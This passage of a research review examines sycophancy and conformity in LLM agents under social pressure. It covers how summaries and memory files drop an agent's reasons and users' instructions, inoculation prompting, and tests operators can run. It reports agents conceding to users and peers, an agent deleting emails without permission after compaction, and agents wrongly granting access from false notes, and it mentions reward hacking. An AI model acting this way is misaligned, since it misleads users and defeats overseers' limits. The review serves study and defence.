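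Repeated pressure can have less effect than a single challenge. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) compared the two in five models that answer questions about images. With repeated pressure, the rate at which models gave in to the user in their reasoning fell from 37% to 11% in Grok-4.2-Reasoning and from 61% to 57% in Mistral-Small-4, but it did not fall in the other three.

The wording of a challenge can also determine whether giving in makes a model's answers better or worse. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a Claude Haiku model gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated a fairly confident opinion, but gave up wrong answers more often when the user only expressed doubt.

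These experiments used scripted or generated challenges, whereas Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of ordinary conversations between 38 students and GPT-4.1 Mini, averaging 90 requests per student. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, such as whether the user had been wrong not to react more enthusiastically to something. The conflicts came from an online forum whose members had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. They counted an answer as sycophantic if it did not suggest the user had done anything wrong.

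The models answered with no earlier conversation, with one student's full conversation history, or with a short profile of the student summarizing that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers with no context | Change with full history (points) | Change with profile (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
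| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, the profile had a much larger effect than the full history, even though it replaced the whole transcript, including the assistant's earlier replies. So those increases did not depend on the model rereading its own agreeable answers. The prompt with the profile also told the model to personalize its advice, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user.

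GPT-4.1 Mini wrote all the replies in the full histories, so the other four models were reading another model's answers, and the results don't isolate the effect of a model's own words. Unrelated synthetic conversations also raised sycophancy by 15 points in Llama 4 Scout and 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so extra text can make some models more agreeable even when it contains nothing about the user.

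None of the five studies in the next table asked agents for a private answer, and none removed an agent's own statements while leaving the rest of the context unchanged.

| Study | What the researchers compared | The agent's own earlier words |
|---|---|---|
| Geng and colleagues | Answers before and after arguing, reading or research | Stayed in the context after arguments; none during reading |
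| Mehdizadeh and Hilbert | Different shares of peers who disagreed | An invented earlier answer in every prompt |
| Hao and colleagues | Reconsidering with and without peers' answers | No comparison with the first answer hidden |
| Jain and colleagues | No context, full histories and profiles | Missing from the profiles, along with the rest of the transcript |
| Temkit | Items alone and after earlier verdicts | Missing from the baseline, along with the items they were about |

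### Cooperation that ended with the group

*Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether cooperation would outlast the influence that produced it. The study used a public-goods game, in which everyone gains if all contribute, but each player gains more by keeping their money.

Ten agents started with ten tokens each and decided in every round how much of their wealth to put into a shared pool. The program tripled the pool and divided it equally among them. An agent who contributed one token therefore got back 0.3 of a token from it, while the group got three in total. In some groups, one or two of the ten were "anchoring agents", programmed to contribute everything in every round.

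Without anchoring agents, contributions typically started at around 55% of an agent's wealth and then fell. One anchoring agent roughly stopped the decline, and two made contributions rise. But the other agents did not become more generous relative to what they predicted others would give, and with two anchoring agents they became slightly less generous by that measure.

After ten rounds, the researchers told each agent that it would play a single round with nine strangers. They removed the contribution history and the anchoring agents, and kept only the agent's latest summary of its beliefs. Agents from groups with anchoring agents did not contribute significantly more in this round than agents from groups without them.

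Each model returned to its own default when it played with strangers. Gemini 2.5 Flash still gave generously, DeepSeek-V3 gave about four of its ten tokens, and GPT-4.1 gave very little. Hu and colleagues write that most agents reverted to self-interest, which is a less precise description. The one exception was that GPT-4.1 contributed more to the strangers if it had played with two anchoring agents in a group where everyone could see each player's contributions.

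The agent's own written summary carried over to the new game, but in most conditions it was not enough to preserve the effect of the anchoring agents. However, a summary of how one group behaved may give an agent little reason to trust strangers, and the researchers did not run the final round without the summary to see what it contributed. They also did not ask the agents privately whether they thought cooperation was right.

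### Shifts that outlasted the agents who caused them

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result from groups of 50 agents, in which each agent supported either opinion A or opinion B. At each step, the program picked an agent at random, showed it a list of the other agents' current opinions and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent had no memory of earlier steps and did not see its own current opinion.

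Across nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, nearly all the results fitted one formula. Written in log-odds, it is

log-odds of choosing A = 2βh + 2βm

Here h is the agent's own lean towards A, and β is how strongly it follows the majority. The balance of opinion, m, runs from -1 when everyone supports B to +1 when everyone supports A. The formula includes the agent's lean and what others say, but not what the agent itself says.

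As an invented example, suppose β is 2 and h is 0.1. In an evenly divided group, an agent chooses A 60% of the time. If only 10% of the group supports A, m is -0.8 and the agent chooses A about 6% of the time. Because 6% is less than 10%, support for A shrinks further, and the group stays with B even though every member leans towards A. If the lean h were 0.3 instead, the agent would choose A about 12% of the time, so support for A would grow and the group would eventually return to it.

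The researchers then added "stubborn" agents that supported B whatever the others said, and later removed them. In one example, they added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma 3 27B agents choosing between gender self-identification and biological sex classification. The group moved to the stubborn agents' position and stayed there after the researchers removed them. When the choice was between renewable and non-renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents caused only a temporary shift.

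Thirty-five stubborn agents among 50 ordinary ones is a large intervention, but De Marzo and colleagues report that fewer than 10% stubborn agents were enough for some pairs of opinions. They estimate that a group can get stuck on the opinion opposite to the one it leans toward for more than 60% of opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B and about 30% with GPT-5 mini.

None of the 50 agents had internalized the new opinion. Each would still follow its original lean if asked alone, because the shift existed only in the list of opinions the agents showed one another. An agent's statement could affect its own later answer only by influencing other agents whose opinions it then read. Ye and colleagues' opinion model also allows for this indirect route.

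The two studies differ mainly in what the researchers removed. Hu and colleagues removed the anchoring agents, the rest of the group and the record of contributions together. De Marzo and colleagues removed only the stubborn agents and left everyone those agents had influenced, so each remaining agent still faced a majority. Agents in the first study also had to give up tokens to contribute to the pool, while agents in the second gave up nothing to support an opinion.

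In the promotion debate, a sponsor's departure would not necessarily end the pressure either. If the other committee members had already adopted the sponsor's view, an agent might keep endorsing the candidate because of pressure from them, and its endorsements would help keep them in agreement.

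## Agents that run for days or weeks

An agent that works for weeks produces more text than its context can hold, so an endorsement from its first day will eventually drop out of the transcript. A program may summarize the endorsement, the agent may copy it to a memory file, other agents may act on it, and a developer may train a later model on it. The text changes at each step, and it can lose the agent's reason for taking the position while keeping the position itself.

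An agent's history can lack part of its reason for agreeing from the start. In the debates that Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues ran, the history never included the agents' confidential explanations for agreeing. The prompt did describe the sponsor, which gave the agents a clue about why they had agreed.

### What a summary keeps

When the context fills up, the program running an agent usually has a model summarize the work so far, deletes the old text and continues from the summary. Developers call this compaction. According to *Slipstream* (2026), compaction is routine in long runs and often starts well before the context is full.

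*RECAP* (2026) prompts the model to summarize progress, "key decisions made", important context, next steps and any data needed to continue. The list does not include the reasons for the decisions. If an agent endorsed the promotion because the sponsor controls next year's budget, the endorsement clearly belongs in the summary, but the reason would be included only if the model treated it as important context.

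Summaries often lose information of this kind. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access, and an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and after ten summaries about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work roughly six times as often as descriptions of what to build. But two models with large contexts scored about the same on their tasks whether their context was summarized often or rarely, so an operator watching only task scores would not notice the loss.

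In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to suggest emails for deletion but to wait for permission before deleting any. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before its context was compacted into a summary, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of the sessions. In 28 of those 30, the instruction to wait was missing from the summary. Across the paper's larger tests, the summarizing methods kept an average of 17% of such instructions.

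Both studies tracked instructions from users, and nobody appears to have tracked an agent's reasons for conceding. The agent can carry on with the task without those reasons, as it can without the instructions, so a summary that focuses on progress would probably drop the reasons too.

Placing the reason next to the endorsement might help keep the two together in later summaries. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), an agent saw a block of ten invented facts once, and the researchers then deleted the file containing them. Each of 246 later summaries, some written with a separate memory store and some without, contained either all ten facts or none. But those facts were items of the same kind in a single list, and a decision may be easier to separate from its explanation.

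*Beyond Compaction* (2026) also points out that an agent can't detect an omission by reading the summary. If the summary records only that the agent supports the promotion, the agent can't tell from it whether it was convinced or gave way.

### From a conversation to a memory file

Some agents write notes that they read in later conversations. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models in two systems that do this. In one task, a user insisted that throwing belongings away is never right and wanted a method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent saved this as the user's preference. In a new conversation, someone asked for a decluttering guide for clients and didn't mention the method, but the agent still advised the clients to catalogue every item.

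When an agent agreed to remember or apply a user's claim, it saved the claim in 68.6% of runs. The agent's record gave the claim more authority than the user had in 75.2% of these agreeable runs, and dropped the claim's source in 53.5%.

On average across four measures, later answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs when the agent had saved it and 35.6% when it had not. The agents chose what to save, so some of this gap could be due to certain claims being more likely to be both saved and accepted. But the gap was still 28.4 percentage points when comparing runs of the same task. The newest models relied on the claims much less, though their rate was still higher when they had saved a claim (40.8%) than when they had not (16.8%).

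The saved claims came from the user, so these figures combine the effect of the user's words with the effect of the agent's agreement. They are still the closest evidence on what happens when an agent accommodates someone and then writes the result down.

The wording of a note also affects how much an agent relies on it. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave agents that controlled access to a computer system a false note about an employee's clearance. When the note said that her clearance was "admin", all five models wrongly granted 81% of her requests. Adding "a user states" to the note made no difference to three of them, made almost none to a fourth, and reduced the rate to 47% in Claude Haiku. When the note said that she was "probably" an admin, the two Claude models granted none of the requests and the others granted 24% to 40%. These were small, constructed scenarios, so the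 comparison between wordings is more informative than the exact rates.

Kwon also passed tentative remarks through two commercial memory products, mem0 and LangMem. Both rewrote every remark as a confident statement of fact, while a store that kept each remark word for word never did. An agent that said it could "probably live with" a promotion might therefore read in its notes a week later that it supports the promotion.

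Memory products can lose an agent's objections as well. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) created conversations in which a user defended an immoral choice, then asked models which choice was right. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 switched to the user's choice on questions it had answered correctly without any context.

| What GPT-5.2 read before the question | Switched to the user's choice |
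|---|---|
| The full conversation | 5.7% |
| Memories from Zep | 18.1% |
| Memories from MemOS | 34.3% |
| Memories from Mem0 | 41.2% |

The researchers also varied whether the assistant had supported or criticized the user's view in the original conversation. With Zep, the assistant's criticism lowered the switching rate from 24.8% to 15.7%. With Mem0, the rate barely changed (43.7% versus 42.1%), which suggests that Mem0's memories kept the user's opinion but not the assistant's reply. An agent using such a system could lose the record of its disagreement even if it never conceded anything.

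### When other agents read the result

An agent that hands its work to another usually has to supply a single answer, plan or form entry. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes how this turns unresolved uncertainty into a commitment that the next agent treats as a premise. If the promotion committee's agent enters "recommendation: promote", the agent preparing the new contract receives no information about the sponsor or the missing evidence unless the form has a field for them.

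An agent that has lost track of why it conceded could then mistake other agents' agreement for independent confirmation, even though that agreement partly results from its own concession. Huang and colleagues found that agents were far more likely to adopt a false answer once several others had done so.

Field studies can show how public statements develop over much longer periods than a laboratory debate. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed about seven million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, a social network without human users. The agents had memories of their past posts and actions, and chose for themselves what to post and whom to follow. Most started with a "backstory" that gave them a personality.

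Over the 13 months of data, the agents' posts came to resemble their backstories less. The similarity between connected agents' posts also rose about sixfold within a year of connecting. Agents already tended to follow others like themselves, so Hashemi and Macy tracked similarity from the time each connection began. They found the same increase among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory.

Hashemi and Macy interpret this as consistent with social influence. But topics that spread across the whole platform could also make connected agents more alike. Agents could also unfollow one another, so the pairs that lasted a year may have been unusually compatible.

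The study didn't collect agents' private answers, so it can't show whether an agent adopted its neighbours' views or only wrote like them. It also didn't test whether removing agents' own posts from their memories would change their next posts. But it does make drift a more realistic worry, since an agent's initial description evidently did not keep its public behaviour fixed for months.

### When a concession becomes training data

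Summaries, memory files and other agents' messages affect an agent through its context. Training changes the model's weights, so a concession used as a training example could affect conversations that contain no trace of the sponsor or the endorsement.

Two papers from October 2025, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, tested a way to limit this kind of spread. Researchers start with training examples that show an unwanted behaviour. They add an instruction requesting the behaviour to each prompt, leave the responses unchanged, and train the model on the edited examples. They then use the model without the added instruction.

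In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions, half in Spanish and half in French. The model then answered unrelated questions in Spanish about 60% of the time and in French about 40%. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the Spanish examples only, without changing the answers, the trained model reliably answered in French.

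In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) report the experiment closest to social accommodation. They trained a small Gemma model on conversations in which a user proposed the correct solution to a maths problem and the assistant praised it. The model learned to agree with wrong solutions too. Adding "Behave as if the above solution is correct" to the training prompts reduced this sycophancy, usually with a small loss of accuracy. Changing "Behave" to "Respond" made the instruction much less effective, and instructions to praise the user mostly failed.

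Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by making the response less surprising. Training adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −ln(probability of the response given the prompt)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 1% chance of endorsing a weak candidate when the prompt gives it no reason to. Training it on an example of endorsement then gives a loss of 4.6 and pushes it strongly towards endorsing. If the prompt tells the model to side with the sponsor and this raises the chance to 60%, the loss is only 0.5 and the weights need to change less. The model can then learn to endorse weak candidates when told to, without becoming more inclined to do so in general.

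Some evidence supports this explanation. Tan and colleagues taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and the prompt "You are Bob" then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. Wichers and colleagues found that prompts that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four settings. But in a fifth setting, their prompts protected the model even though none of them made it cheat on coding tasks before training, so surprise is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

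The behaviour can also come back when a prompt resembles the training prompt. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions when the prompt asked for them. They then asked unrelated questions, keeping that instruction in the prompt. A model trained on another model's wrong answers gave harmful or otherwise misaligned replies 21.6% of the time, compared with 11.6% for a model trained on its own wrong answers. Training a model on its own past conversations would be closer to training it on its own wrong answers, although a Qwen model did not benefit in the same way.

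Anyone training on an agent's transcripts should therefore keep the source of the pressure in the prompt. Deleting mentions of the sponsor to make the examples tidier would leave an endorsement with no visible cause. Tan and colleagues cite work by Ariana Azarbal and others in which removing explanatory context from training examples increased reward hacking, where a model games its scoring instead of doing the task. Nobody appears to have tested inoculation on concessions that agents made under social pressure.

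### A test that an operator can run

An operator who has saved an agent's transcripts can check whether the agent's own statements are affecting its private answers. The operator asks the same private question in four contexts: the full transcript, the transcript without the agent's turns, the transcript with those turns credited to another agent, and a fresh context with only the question and the original evidence. The table's results for these contexts, 43%, 31%, 37% and 10% in favour of the promotion, are invented.

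| Comparison | Invented result | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript and own turns removed | 43% and 31% | The agent's own turns affect its answer directly |
| Full transcript and own turns credited to another agent | 43% and 37% | It matters that the agent reads the turns as its own |
| Own turns credited to another agent and own turns removed | 37% and 31% | The content of the turns matters, whoever wrote them |
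| Own turns removed and fresh context | 31% and 10% | The situation and other speakers' words affect the answer |

Small samples will miss differences of this size. For an 80% chance of detecting 43% against 31% at the usual 5% significance level (two-sided), the number of runs needed for each version is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.43 × 0.57 + 0.31 × 0.69) / 0.12² ≈ 250

Each run needs to be a separate conversation, because asking the question 250 times after one debate would measure the effect only in that debate, which might be unusual. Detecting the smaller difference between 43% and 37% takes about 1,040 runs per version. Using all four versions of every transcript usually reduces the number of runs needed, because the operator can then compare answers within the same debate.

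Deleting turns can distort the result, because replies to the deleted turns stay in the transcript and the model may detect the gap. Deletion also removes any facts and objections the agent contributed along with its concession. The method of hiding a turn matters too. The small Qwen model that faced three unanimous peers gave in more often when a placeholder replaced its first answer than when it had never given one.

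As a check, the operator can replace only the concession with a neutral sentence of similar length, such as "I have read the file." The operator can also delete the same number of someone else's turns and see how much the answer changes. A third option is to also remove the replies that refer to the concession, although the comparison then includes the concession's indirect effect through those replies.

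Crediting the turns to another agent causes a different problem, because the committee then appears to have an extra supporter. If the model treats that supporter's view as new evidence, its answer may stay high even though it no longer treats the words as its own. A small difference between the answers given with the full and relabelled transcripts is therefore weak evidence that ownership doesn't matter.

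Huang and colleagues have already run something close to three of the four versions, all except the one without the agent's own messages. Before reading any discussion, 0.2% of their agents gave the false answer. After a discussion with three hostile agents, just over half did, whether or not the researchers hid which messages were the agent's own.

If an agent has already compacted its context, the operator should make these changes in the saved transcript and generate a new summary from each version. Editing the summary directly would leave in place any effects the concession had on the rest of it.

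### Remedies and their costs

An agent could write down its view and evidence before a discussion and reread the note before deciding. No published experiment seems to have tested this with agents under social pressure. The closest evidence is that most of the tested models were more likely to keep their first answer when they could see it. The note would also help an agent keep a mistaken first view. The agent may be less rigid if the note lists the evidence and what would change its mind instead of stating a verdict, but this is also untested.

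Keeping the note out of the agent's context avoids this problem. Huang and colleagues recommend recording private answers after every round, so an operator can see changes that agents don't voice. This requires an extra request per agent per round. It also only detects a change, so someone still has to decide whether the agent was persuaded for good reasons.

The case for recording why an agent conceded is somewhat stronger. Wang and colleagues extracted users' instructions into a separate list and attached it to each summary, which raised the share of instructions preserved from 17% to over 90%. A program could do the same with an agent's reasons for agreeing. Kwon's results suggest that such a record should include how sure the agent is, for example "agreed to keep the sponsor's support; evidence still insufficient". Naming only the person who made a claim did little to reduce most models'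 trust in it.

A general warning about memory is a less selective remedy. When Kwon told access agents not to trust a note, they stopped wrongly granting requests, but when the note was correct, they also referred every request to someone else. Mao and colleagues compared several corrections in one model, MiniMax-M3. The table shows how often the model's later answers on the same subject still relied on the user's claim.

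| Correction | In Hermes-Agent | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 37.9% |
| The user takes the claim back in conversation | 33.6% | 35.1% |
| The user asks the agent to correct or delete the note | 30.3% | 31.6% |
| The agent treats every note as unverified | 27.8% | 29.4% |

Treating every note as unverified worked best by this measure, which counts only reliance on bad claims. An agent that ignored all its notes would also score well, but Kwon's experiment shows why ignoring notes could be a serious drawback. A strong instruction not to save the claim worked about as well as editing the note afterwards.

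Fresh-context review gives the question and the original evidence to a copy of the model that has not read the discussion. This removes the agent's own statements, the sponsor and everyone else's arguments at once. Kwon found a related benefit from an independent source. When agents could check a false note against a reliable directory, the three models tested made every decision correctly. The reviewer likewise needs the original documents, because a summary could repeat the concession the reviewer is supposed to check.

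But a fresh reviewer also lacks what the agent rightly learned. In the study by Bensal and colleagues, giving a model memories of a user's correct view corrected 72% to 87% of its initially wrong answers to moral questions. A reviewer without those memories would presumably repeat the original mistakes. It also has the same weights as the agent, so it can't be relied on to catch errors that come from training.

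When the agent and the reviewer disagree about a consequential decision, such as a promotion, the operator could look at the evidence rather than automatically prefer either answer. If the agent can point to a document or argument the reviewer lacked, the operator can add it to the fresh context and ask again. If the only new material is the sponsor's wishes and the agent's own endorsements, the operator has good reason to set the agent's answer aside.
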